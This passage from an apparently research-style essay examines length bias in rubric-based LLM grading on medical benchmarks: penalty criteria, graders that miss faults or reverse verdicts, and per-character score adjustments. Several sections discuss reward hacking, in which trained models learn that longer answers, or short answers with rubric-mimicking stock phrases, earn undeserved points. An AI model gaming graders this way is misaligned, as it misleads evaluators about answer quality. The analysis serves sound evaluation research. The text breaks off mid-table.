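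Health-SCORE's criterion against long, redundant or needlessly detailed answers probably helps shorten answers, but it can't be the main reason they got shorter. Training on Health-SCORE cut the average answer by 319 tokens. Training on the physicians' rubrics, which had no such standing criterion although some of them penalise wordiness, cut it by 258 tokens, about four-fifths as much.

The task is a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues trained on HealthBench's "health data" prompts, which include tasks like rewriting a doctor's notes in a standard format. In their example, a parent reports a child's ear infection, the prescribed treatment and the follow-up date, and asks for a structured note. The untrained model added examination findings and treatments that the parent hadn't mentioned, and scored −0.25. The trained model's note was much shorter, kept to the reported facts and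 scored 0.82. An extra paragraph of health advice may happen to meet one more criterion, but an extra paragraph in a clinical note is more likely to be invented, which one of the 29 criteria forbids.

Whether the model can see the criteria may also matter. Yang and colleagues put them in the prompt during training, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues did not. A model that can't see the rubric can improve its chances by covering everything the rubric might ask for, which takes a lot of words. Seeing the criteria makes a large difference to what a model covers. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the medical criteria to their untrained model, the panel scored its answers 0.75, against 0.25 without them. In the run with GPT-4o-mini, training without the criteria in the prompt never raised the score above 0.38. Hidden criteria would account for both the length and the broad coverage in that study, though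 these results don't prove that they cause long answers.

A KL penalty seems less likely to explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues used one too, and their answers still grew longer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* needed a strong penalty to prevent the growth. The Health-SCORE penalty started much weaker than either, although it was adjusted automatically to keep the model close to its starting point. The amount of training could matter more. All of the Health-SCORE training and evaluation took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 600 for each of the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. A model that trains for less time has less opportunity to learn that longer answers score higher, though this would better explain why answers stay the same length than why they get shorter.

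No study has varied these conditions one at a time. The simplest test would train one model on both advice and note-writing, with the criteria visible in half the runs and hidden in the other half. Yang and colleagues caution that short answers can also exploit a rubric, for instance by using stock phrases or addressing only the criteria that a grader checks most easily.

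## Length and criteria that deduct points

When a grader wrongly marks a penalty criterion as met, the answer loses points it should have kept. If graders are more likely to wrongly mark any criterion as met when an answer is long, then in a rubric with enough penalties, the undeserved deductions could partly offset the undeserved points. But if faults are harder to notice in long answers, those answers also avoid deductions they deserve.

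### How rubrics score a fault

HealthBench's scoring formula subtracts points when a response has a fault, while the flipped formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use awards points when the fault is absent.

Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for naming the right drug and 4 for the right dose, and deducts 5 for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs:

| Answer (all figures invented) | Fault subtracts points | Absence of fault earns points |
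|---|---|---|
| Names the drug, no fault | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73 |
| Names the drug, has the fault | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10 | 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40 |
| Nothing useful, no fault | 0 ÷ 10 = 0.00 | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |

If P is the total of the positive points and N the total of the penalty points, then

flipped score = (P × original score + N) ÷ (P + N)

For any one question, the two formulas therefore rank answers identically, unless negative scores are clipped to zero. The flipped scores are higher and closer together, so the same improvement raises them less. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against their stronger grader, for example, the HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 under the original formula and from 0.474 to 0.539 under the flipped one.

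Under Med Evidence Bench's harsher rule for safety-critical errors, an answer can keep its whole score because the grader missed one violation, or lose it all because of one false positive. Zhao and colleagues tested their grader at six stages of reasoning. Only in detecting critical errors did it score lower against physicians than physicians scored against one another (a macro-F1 of 0.906 against 0.930). This difference may be due to chance, since the grader's confidence interval runs from 0.825 to 0.970.

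Rubrics also differ in what "met" means for a fault. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) repeats HealthBench's note that a good answer should get "false" on a criterion with negative points. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) applies the same rule even to criteria that begin "fails to". But under a grading prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the grader should pass a criterion about something to avoid only if that thing is absent. Readers can't interpret a count of "met" verdicts on faults without knowing which rule the grader was given.

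### Three predictions

Length could affect verdicts on faults in at least three ways. A long answer is likely to contain something that resembles almost any description, so the grader may judge criteria met more often, whether they describe faults or merits. The grader may also miss more faults in a long answer, because caveats and headings make it look careful or because a fault in the middle is harder to notice. Or long answers may contain more real faults, in which case the extra deductions would be correct.

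These predictions differ in how they depend on the wording:

| Effect of length | "Recommends an unsafe dose" (−8) | "Contains no unsafe dose" (+8) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader says "met" more often | more deductions | more credit |
| Grader misses more violations | fewer deductions | more credit |
| Answer has more real faults | more deductions | less credit |

Both wordings are needed, because a rise in deductions on the left-hand criterion could come from real faults or from a grader that marks criteria as met too readily. Results on the right-hand criterion would distinguish these causes. Several effects could also occur at once and cancel each other out.

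The table applies only when the fault is something stated in the answer. Many penalty criteria instead deduct points for an omission, like the haemophilia rubric's "Fails to direct the user to call emergency help". A longer answer can legitimately avoid that deduction by including the instruction.

Criteria that penalize omissions seem to be common in HealthBench. The averages under the two formulas imply that penalties make up roughly a third of all its points. But Mahmoud and colleagues classify only 22.5% of its weight as absence-based, meaning that it rewards the absence of errors or unwanted content. A good part of the penalty weight must therefore be on criteria they classify as presence-based, and these are probably penalties for omissions. If longer answers trigger fewer penalties on HealthBench, this may be because they leave less out.

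### What absence-based criteria show

Mahmoud and colleagues took 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts from RubricHub, the collection of ready-made rubrics behind their training data, and used a language model to sort them by what the grader has to check. They then followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints of the training run with the stronger grader. As in DistressBench, the correlations compare answers to the same prompt.

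| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied, before → after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% → 58.4% | +0.296 |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% → 46.1% | +0.323 |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% → 33.7% | +0.374 |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% | +0.421 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% → 59.9% | +0.113 |
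| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% → 42.5% | +0.525 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% → 39.1% | +0.068 |
| Constraints | 5.0% | 59.4% → 53.0% | −0.087 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% → 49.6% | −0.005 |

(The remaining weight is on criteria that fit neither group.) A verified-correctness criterion might require that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements. A constraint forbids something specific, such as inventing eligibility rules.

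Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rises strongly with length, but satisfaction of absence-based criteria as a whole doesn't change with it, much like the near-zero correlations for restraint in DistressBench. All of RubricHub's weights are positive, so "satisfied" means that the fault is absent, as in the right-hand column of the predictions table. Satisfaction would correlate positively with length if the grader said "met" more often or missed more violations in longer responses, and negatively if it detected more real faults in them. The correlation is slightly negative for constraints, which suggests real faults, and slightly positive for correctness criteria. Each correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so no single effect is clearly dominant.

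The near-zero overall correlation is less informative than it looks, because perhaps only two or three of the about 26 criteria per prompt are absence-based. A percentage based on so few verdicts is noisy, which weakens any correlation. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because criteria about mentioning a topic have even less weight and still have a correlation of +0.296.

The +0.525 can't be attributed to length alone, because later checkpoints wrote longer answers but also differed in everything else the model had learned during training. The satisfaction rates come from a panel of three strong models, and a weaker grader might behave differently.

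Presence-based criteria, which carried 90.2% of the weight, added about 13.4 percentage points to the overall satisfaction rate during training, while absence-based criteria, which carried 8.6%, subtracted less than 0.2. With equal weight on each group, the total would still have risen by about 6.5 points, because the absence-based verdicts barely changed. Heavier penalties for faults wouldn't have made the longer answers score lower here unless the rubric also covered more of their faults, for instance by penalizing wordiness.

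HealthBench splits its weight more evenly, with 76.1% on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. On its prompts, satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 0.406 to 0.493 during the same run, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria stayed at about 0.71. Mahmoud and colleagues also correlate satisfaction of each type with the number of claims in the answer, which is only a rough substitute for length. The correlation is +0.166 for presence-based criteria and +0.020 for absence-based ones, which is not distinguishable from zero.

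### More incorrect claims, better correctness verdicts

On the RubricHub rubrics, satisfaction of constraints fell by 6.3 percentage points, while satisfaction of correctness criteria rose by 2.9 points. On the HealthBench rubrics, satisfaction of constraints fell from 0.739 to 0.694, while satisfaction of correctness criteria rose from 0.685 to 0.732.

The rise is odd because the number of incorrect claims in the answers also rose during training. When the panel rated answers without a rubric, its ratings of factual correctness fell on HealthBench too, by 0.42 points. The panel apparently found more errors when asked to look for errors in general than when checking the criteria about correctness.

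Missed violations would explain this. A criterion such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements" requires the grader to check every claim, and an answer with nearly three times as much text gives it far more to check. The correlations between satisfaction and the number of incorrect claims point the same way:

| Type of criterion | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Verified correctness | +0.039 | −0.029 |
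| Constraints | −0.141 | −0.086 |

If a correctness check works, graders should judge it met less often as incorrect claims accumulate, but here the rate hardly changes. Constraints work better, perhaps because they specify which fault the grader should look for.

There are other explanations. Some correctness criteria may concern one particular fact, and training could have taught the model to get that fact right while adding errors elsewhere. Every verdict would then be correct. Others may require correct content to be present, which would help to explain why the untrained model satisfied only 36.2% of the correctness criteria on RubricHub. Once an answer fails a criterion that forbids all errors, further errors don't change the verdict. That would hide some of the decline, although it can't produce a rise. The count of incorrect claims could also be wrong.

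To find out, medical experts could mark which answers violate each correctness criterion, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses a larger share of those violations in the later, longer answers, it is detecting them less reliably. If the share stays the same, the criteria are too narrow to cover most of the new errors, a problem that a better grader wouldn't fix.

### Getting the direction wrong

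A grader can also find the fault and still return the wrong verdict, because "met" lowers the score on a penalty criterion but raises it on the others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well a grader follows the meaning of a criterion. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and used another model to reverse the meaning of a criterion for each. The answer stayed the same, so the verdict should have changed. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed to change its verdict in 83.2% of the pairs of original and reversed criteria for Gemma's answers and 67.8% for Llama's.

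| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

These figures probably overstate the error, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reversed version. Suppose the original criterion is "Gives a specific dose". If the reversed version is "Does not give a specific dose", exactly one of the two must be true. But if it is "Advises against giving a specific dose", an answer that never discusses dosing fails both, and the grader is right to mark both "not met". Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meanings were reversed, but either wording could pass that check. According to the grader, Gemma's answers met at most 133 of the 1,000 criteria, so this could have happened often.

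A companion test avoids that problem by keeping the criterion fixed. For each of 493 conversations, a model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The grader judged both answers correctly in only 37.7% of cases, and in 17.8% it passed the violating answer and failed the satisfying one. Some of these reversals could have happened because the grader misinterpreted penalty criteria, though the model that wrote the answers could have misinterpreted them too.

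When reversing a criterion didn't change the grader's verdict, that verdict was nearly always "not met". A grader with this bias withholds points on ordinary criteria and misses violations on penalty criteria. Other graders have the opposite bias. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of candidate graders, another Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave false positives in 37.1% of its medical verdicts and false negatives in only 1.0%. On penalty criteria, a grader like that would deduct points for violations that aren't in the response. Because a grader's starting bias depends on the model, the effect of length on penalties may too. Neither study tested whether length changes that bias.

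Qwen2.5-7B is also small and old. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested six current low-cost models on dialogues in which a helper supports someone in distress. They wrote each of 12 criteria as an affirmative sentence and as a negated sentence with the same meaning. The models gave the two versions different verdicts in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, although ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the disagreements.

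On the shorter, constructed dialogues, Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model run for reference, never changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated versions of a criterion in English, and did so in 3.5% of cases in Korean. In one Korean case, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the criterion that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". It correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, but returned "violated". Reading the rest of the answer more carefully wouldn't prevent that error, so there's no obvious reason for length to make it more common. However, these criteria carried no deductions, and no human labelled the verdicts.

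Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, a Chinese legal benchmark with 12,337 criteria, try to prevent such errors in the grading prompt. They explain at length that "true" on a negative criterion means the answer has the problem, and that any description of what a good answer would do is only background. The prompt ends by stating whether the criterion is negative. The grader agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of verdicts (a kappa of 0.59), but that figure covers all criteria, not just negative ones, and nobody graded the same answers without the extra instructions to measure their effect.

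Another rule in the same prompt could weaken the penalties. The grader must answer "not met" if the relevant passage is too general or if matching it to the criterion takes several steps of inference. This helps keep vague text from earning points, but it also lets vague or implied faults avoid deductions. For example, one of the benchmark's penalties deducts 8 points if an answer assumes, without ever questioning it, that two people agreed on a loan. A long answer could make that assumption across several paragraphs without stating it, and a grader following the rule might well not deduct the points.

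### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have lengthened answers and counted how many penalties the grader then applied or missed. The evidence on length and penalty criteria is therefore correlational, and most of it concerns criteria that award points when something is absent. Li and colleagues counted planted faults but did not vary the length of the text around them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the needless high-risk test barely changed the reward, but it isn't clear how many rubrics had a criterion against it.

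To test directly whether length causes grading errors on criteria that deduct points, researchers could start with answers that experts have confirmed to be free of the faults in the rubric. They would add one fault to half of the answers, such as an unsafe dose that a penalty criterion describes, and grade every answer with and without harmless padding. Length causes missed violations if the grader overlooks more of the added faults in padded answers, and it causes false positives if the grader deducts more points from fault-free answers once they are padded. Detecting a rise in missed violations from 20% to 30% would require about 290 added faults at each length (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level), or probably fewer if the same faults appear at both lengths.

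That design can't show whether long answers naturally contain more faults, because the researchers choose how many to plant. Physicians could test this by counting the safety-critical errors in Zhao and colleagues' concise and detailed answers and comparing their counts with the grader's. If both counts rise with length, the extra deductions are deserved, but if only the physicians' count rises, the grader is missing the additional errors.

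## Adjusting scores for length after grading

Benchmark builders can leave every verdict unchanged and subtract an estimated effect of length from the total score. This requires only the scores, the response lengths and one or two extra numbers.

The best-known precedent is the length-controlled version of the pairwise benchmark AlpacaEval, which dates from 2024. It fits a logistic regression that predicts each win or loss partly from the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets that difference to zero and predicts the win rate again. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses). If the regression attributes 0.25 of that to the model's longer answers, 0.16 remains, and the adjusted win rate is 54%. (These figures are invented.)

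A rubric grader judges one answer at a time, so there is no second answer whose length could serve as the reference. Anyone who adapts the method to rubrics has to choose a reference length and decide how many points a given amount of text is worth.

### A fixed deduction per character

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, uses a simple rule:

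adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and c is 2.94 × 10⁻⁵. On a scale of 0 to 100, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains 1.47 for every 500 below.

OpenAI estimated the adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Like the slopes Zhao and colleagues measured, this estimate combines points for better content with points from grading errors.

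OpenAI argues for adjusting scores for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, needless length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians, and developers could raise scores by lengthening answers without improving the model. It also acknowledges that a longer answer may be better because it contains more valuable information.

OpenAI applies the same rule with different slopes to the older versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians agreed on.

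| Benchmark | c | Points per 500 characters | GPT-5's score before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 | 96.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.47 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench | 5.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.99 | 63.1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 7.84 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.92 | 41.6 |

The steepest slope is almost twenty times the shallowest. Room to improve must explain part of the difference, since a model that already scores 96 can gain at most four points by writing more. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 scores lower on HealthBench Professional than on HealthBench, yet its slope on HealthBench Professional is only half as steep. The gain from verbosity evidently depends a lot on the rubric, so the slope on one benchmark doesn't predict the slope on another.

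The adjustment makes a large difference to the older HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports these results for eight of the company's models:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
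| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |

On HealthBench, the adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.5 points below GPT-5, a model from the previous year. Afterward, the gap is 0.7 points. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise, so the exact order after adjustment probably means little. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI recommends instead, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the same eight models.

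### A lead that changes hands

Adjusting for length can also change the order of models from different companies on HealthBench Professional. With GPT-5-mini as the grader and the models' thinking modes switched off, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.94 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.36. After adjustment, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.08.

Because the rule is linear, the size of each deduction reveals the average length of the answers. Claude Opus 5 lost 10.18 points, or 0.1018 on the scale from 0 to 1:

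0.1018 ÷ 0.0000294 ≈ 3,460 characters above 2,000, or about 5,460 in total

GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.28 points, which implies an average of about 3,120 characters. (This works only if nobody clips the individual scores before averaging. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes HealthBench Professional in a set of medical benchmarks, follows the same order: it adjusts each of a model's 4,200 grades, averages them, and clips only the final mean.)

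Claude Opus 5's answers were therefore about 2,350 characters longer, and its unadjusted lead was 5.58 points. The two models would tie at a deduction of 1.19 points per 500 characters, about four-fifths of OpenAI's figure of 1.47. Claude Opus 5 would keep its lead only if the right deduction is less than 1.19.

If the aim is only to remove grading errors, the deduction should probably be smaller. In the runs that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against their stronger grader, the whole panel rejected only 15% to 28% of the newly gained points. Those models' responses got longer through training rather than a verbosity setting, and counting only unanimous rejections misses some errors. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol would come out ahead on this reasoning only if about 80% of the gain from verbosity were undeserved. Anyone defending the adjusted ranking would need another reason to deduct points for length.

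The slope may also be inaccurate for this comparison. OpenAI estimated it from its own models, and Claude Opus 5 may gain more or less from extra text than those models do. HealthBench Professional's protocol uses GPT-5.4 as the grader, but this comparison used GPT-5-mini. Graders differ widely in their false-positive rates, so the same extra text could earn a different number of points from each.

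The choice of slope matters even more on HealthBench Hard. Before adjustment, the same two models scored almost the same, with 38.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.29 for Claude Opus 5. After an adjustment of 3.92 points per 500 characters, they scored 41.21 and 31.97. Their answers differed by only about 1,140 characters on average, but that was enough to widen the gap from 0.3 points to about 9.

### What a single slope removes

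A deduction based only on length takes as many points from a long answer full of useful content as from a padded one of equal length. Suppose that, among the invented answers from the first section, the original has 2,000 characters and both longer versions have 4,000. Each longer version would then lose 5.88 points under HealthBench Professional's rule.

| Answer (all figures invented) | Score it deserves | Expected score from the grader | After adjustment |
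|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Padded, no new content | 40 | 52 | 46.1 |
| Longer, two real additions | 60 | 62 | 56.1 |

The padded answer still scores three points more than the original, although it's no better. The answer with real additions leads the original by only 13 points, when it should lead by 20. Using one slope for both has therefore corrected too little for padding and too much for added content. A steeper slope would remove more of the padded answer's lead but also more of the lead the other answer deserves, while a shallower slope would preserve more of both. Rein and colleagues' adjustment of DistressBench and Zhao and colleagues' adjustment of their medical benchmark have the same limitation, which both teams acknowledge.

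The adjustment also doesn't correct wrong verdicts. In the haemophilia case, the criterion for a specific dose is worth 8 of the 25 positive points, or 32 points on a scale of 100. At HealthBench's rate, a vague 150-character sentence on dosing lowers the score by 0.9 points. If the grader wrongly marks the criterion as met because of that sentence, the answer gains a net 31 points. A sentence of the same length that gives the correct dose has the same effect on the adjusted score. The answer would have to add more than 5,000 characters before the deduction cancelled the gain from that one false positive.

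The rule therefore most heavily penalizes padding such as repetition and irrelevant text, which gains little credit anyway, and barely penalizes short statements that imitate the rubric. *Autorubric* also provides a length penalty, and any penalty based on length alone will have this weakness.

A straight line may be the wrong shape as well. Adding 500 characters to a short answer probably brings in more of what the rubric asks for than adding them to an answer that has already covered most of it. Two reinforcement-learning runs of the same medical model give some idea of how far off a straight line can be. One run rewarded the model for each criterion separately and the other for a single overall mark. Their results on HealthBench Hard were:

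| Reward in training | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Implied mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 56.19 | 3.82 | 8,680 |
| One overall mark | 50.50 | 31.94 | 4,370 |

The first run's answers were about 4,300 characters longer. At 3.92 points per 500 characters, the extra length should have added 34 points before adjustment, but the first run scored less than 6 points higher. The runs also differed in their rewards, so comparing them doesn't give a clean estimate of the slope. Even so, the rule removed 52 points from the longer answers, and it's hard to believe that their length had earned them nearly that many. The resulting score of 3.82 makes a model that meets more than half of a difficult rubric look useless, though it may well be too wordy.

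### The choice of reference length

Changing the reference length shifts every model's score by the same amount, so the gap between any two models stays the same. With a reference of 3,000 characters instead of 2,000, each model would gain 2.94 points on HealthBench Professional, and Claude Opus 5 would still trail GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.32 points.

The reference matters when comparing an adjusted score with a fixed standard or an unadjusted score. It also gives very short answers a bonus, which for an empty reply is 5.88 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.68 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.4's adjusted score is 29.1. In practice, penalties for omissions would offset some of this bonus, but a terse model still starts with points that have nothing to do with its content.

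The reference length can also affect rankings when individual scores are limited. Zhao and colleagues stop each answer's score from falling below zero but set no upper limit, so a good short answer can score more than 1. A longer reference would raise some answers' scores above zero and leave others at zero, which could change the gap between two models. Their reference is the median length of the answers in the comparison, so it would shift if they recalculated it after adding wordier models, whereas OpenAI's is fixed at 2,000 characters.

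Characters are also a poor unit for comparing length across languages. A Chinese sentence usually has far fewer characters than its English translation, so under the English rule, a Chinese answer would lose fewer points than an English answer with the same content.

### Estimating the effect from the graded answers

A regression can estimate the effect of length from the same answers whose scores it adjusts, so the estimate doesn't have to come from other models or another benchmark. *NoeVera* uses a mixed-effects model, a regression that can give each task its own baseline, to predict the score each system would get if its answers were 1,240 words long. The adjustment was less than 0.01 and did not change the ranking.

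That result is reassuring for *NoeVera*, whose main system scored 0.80 against 0.62 for an agent with the same tools, but it is less informative about length in general. The adjustment to a system's score is the slope multiplied by the difference between the length of its answers and 1,240 words, so it will be small if the slope is small or if the systems write answers of similar length. The lengths are quite likely to be similar here, since every system ran on GPT-5.5 with the same output cap.

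A regression on existing answers, unlike OpenAI's verbosity experiment, can also penalise better systems for writing more, and the DistressBench trend line might do this. Including a separate term for each system helps, because the slope then comes from differences among each system's own answers. But the slope still combines points that longer answers deserve with points they don't.

The most promising way to separate them is to put human verdicts into the same regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a general framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute. They treat each score as the visible result of a hidden quantity on a continuous scale, and model that quantity as a sum of effects:

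hidden score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the model that wrote the answer + other effects

Estimated cut-off points divide the hidden scale into the marks from 1 to 10 that graders give. To test for length bias, a researcher adds the number of tokens in the answer as another term. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single estimate. The researcher can also set limits beforehand for effects too small to matter and check whether the whole range falls within them.

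A length term alone doesn't settle whether the grader is wrong, because long answers may deserve their higher scores. But Dubois and colleagues also allow effects to interact, which means that the effect of length can differ between a human grader and a language model. For the yes/no verdicts of a rubric, the regression could look like this:

log-odds of "met" = baseline + a × G + b × L + d × G × L

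G is 1 when a language model gives the verdict and 0 when a human does, and L is the length of the answer. The coefficient b measures how strongly human verdicts rise with length, and d measures how much more strongly the language model's verdicts rise.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that humans mark 40% of criteria as met in short answers and 50% in long ones, while the grader marks 42% and 57%. The grader's rate rises by 15 percentage points and the humans' rate by 10, so only the 5-point difference is a sign of grading error. A conventional adjustment would remove all 15 points, while one based on d would remove roughly 5. Kucia and colleagues made the same comparison, but for student essays instead of single criteria.

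The adjustment requires humans to label the same answers that the grader judges. Any length bias that the humans share with the grader would stay in b. Even with these labels, the adjustment would apply only to averages, so it couldn't identify which verdicts were wrong. Dubois and colleagues use simulated data in their examples, which demonstrates the method but doesn't estimate how large the length effect is in real graders.

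### Charging for the reader's time

A benchmark can deduct points for length to correct the grader's errors, or because reading takes time, which matters to a clinician with a bleeding patient. If the deduction is for reading time, a 5,000-character answer should score less than a 2,000-character answer that meets the same criteria, even if the grader judged every criterion correctly. The objection that a length adjustment removes deserved points assumes that the adjustment is meant to correct the grader.

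This is a good argument for some penalty. It also addresses part of the complaint about Claude Opus 5, whose extra 2,350 characters per question are roughly 400 words and take a clinician about a minute and a half to read. It is reasonable for a benchmark to assess whether the additional criteria justify the extra reading time.

The burden on readers is a much weaker argument for the particular slopes in use than for penalizing length at all. OpenAI set the slopes according to how much a model's score rises with verbosity, which need not match the burden on readers. If the deduction reflected that burden, it should be about the same wherever similar people read similar answers. HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus draw on the same pool of conversations, yet an extra 500 characters lowers the score by 3.92 points on Hard and 0.20 on Consensus.

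A constant penalty per character is doubtful too. An extra paragraph does little harm in a literature summary and a great deal in an emergency, and its position matters as much as its length. A reply that opens with a warning and continues with 3,000 characters of background may do less harm than a 1,500-character reply that ends with the same warning.

Asking readers would give a better estimate of how large the length penalty should be. Physicians could choose between pairs of answers in which the longer one meets one more criterion, with the difference in length varying from pair to pair. The difference at which they start to prefer the shorter answer shows how much extra text they will accept to have that criterion met. A penalty based on these choices could be larger or smaller than OpenAI's.

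Another defence of the existing slopes doesn't depend on readers. Verbosity is often a setting, and two copies of the same model that differ only in that setting shouldn't get very different scores for ability. An adjustment estimated by varying the setting gives them roughly equal scores. On this view, the adjustment removes deserved points intentionally, because the adjusted score estimates what each model would achieve at a common length. This seems the most coherent interpretation for comparing models, but a hospital can't use the adjusted scores to find out which model gives better answers at the lengths the models actually produce.

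### How builders respond

A published penalty gives developers a reason to make answers shorter. OpenAI says it doesn't include the details of the penalty in models' prompts, but people who build systems on these models can set any length they like.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system that passes each clinical question through several language-model agents, with a final writing step and a safety and format check. The writing step aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, with a hard limit of 4,000. They tested the system on all 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional. Version 1.0.53 scored 62.7, and they list "length-aware synthesis" among its changes.

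Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* (2026), a web page that collects benchmark results, gives average lengths for that version and an earlier one. If those lengths are right, OpenAI's rule would change the scores as follows:

| Version | Mean length (characters) | Reported score | Score under OpenAI's rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDIA 1.0.50 | 4,383 | 61.7 | 54.7 |
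| MDIA 1.0.53 | 2,789 | 62.7 | 60.4 |

The answers became 36% shorter and the reported score rose by a point, so the removed text had apparently added little to the score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the earlier version scored higher, at 67.7 compared with the system's headline result of 65.9. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty of about two points in each score, and the later version also changed how the system verifies its answers. But under OpenAI's rule, the improvement would be 5.7 points, nearly all of it because the answers were shorter.

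Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results also show how easily adjusted and unadjusted scores get mixed up. They compare their score of 62.7 with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and report a lead of 14.6 points. The scoring formula they describe has no length term, but 48.1 is OpenAI's length-adjusted score for GPT-5.4. The unadjusted score is 51.9. The lead is 10.8 points if neither score is adjusted and about 12.3 if both are.

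The same problem may affect Cruz and Rey-Blanco's comparison with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's best system on the benchmark, which scored 59.0. They report a lead of 3.7 points and caution that it is within the range of chance. If the 59.0 is also an adjusted score, which seems likely since it comes from the same set of published baselines, the lead would shrink to about 1.4 points.

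## Changing the grading prompt or the rubric

Adjusting scores for length doesn't correct wrong verdicts or add missing criteria to the rubric. Benchmark builders can address these problems earlier by changing the grader's instructions or rewriting the rubric. Better instructions can only reduce grading errors, while a better rubric can also include deductions for the burden a long answer puts on the reader.

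### Instructions about length and evidence

The simplest instruction is to ignore length. It probably helps little, because the padding experiments suggest that graders mostly don't give credit for length itself. False positives seem to come from text that resembles what a criterion requires, and a grader can accept such text even while ignoring length.

Telling the grader to credit only what the answer states addresses wrongly given credit more directly. In about a third of the cases of wrong credit that Mahmoud and colleagues collected, the grader had credited something the answer didn't state. The Chinese legal benchmark LEXRUBRIC has such a rule, but its team didn't measure the rule's effect.

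A prompt can also require the grader to quote the passage that meets the criterion. A program can then check that the passage appears in the answer, and a person can quickly see whether it meets the criterion. The haemophilia answer has no dose to quote. A grader might mistakenly quote the advice to adjust the dosage to measured factor levels, but a person would easily spot the error.

Both rules probably increase false negatives, especially when an answer meets a criterion through several scattered sentences. Quotation also helps little with criteria that require something to be absent, because no single passage can show that an answer is free of errors.

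### More careful judging and verbosity bias

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight other ways of running a pairwise judge. None of them is an instruction to ignore length, so the results show only whether more careful judging reduces verbosity bias as a side effect. The main comparisons cover four strategies:

- **Position swap:** the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts disagree.
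- **Rubric:** the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, and gives its verdict separately.
- **Reasoning:** the judge analyses the answers step by step before choosing.
- **Combined:** one prompt asks for both the rubric scores and the reasoning, and the judge runs it in both orders.

The test for verbosity bias uses the 50 expansion pairs described earlier, and a positive figure again means the judge favours the longer text.

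| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
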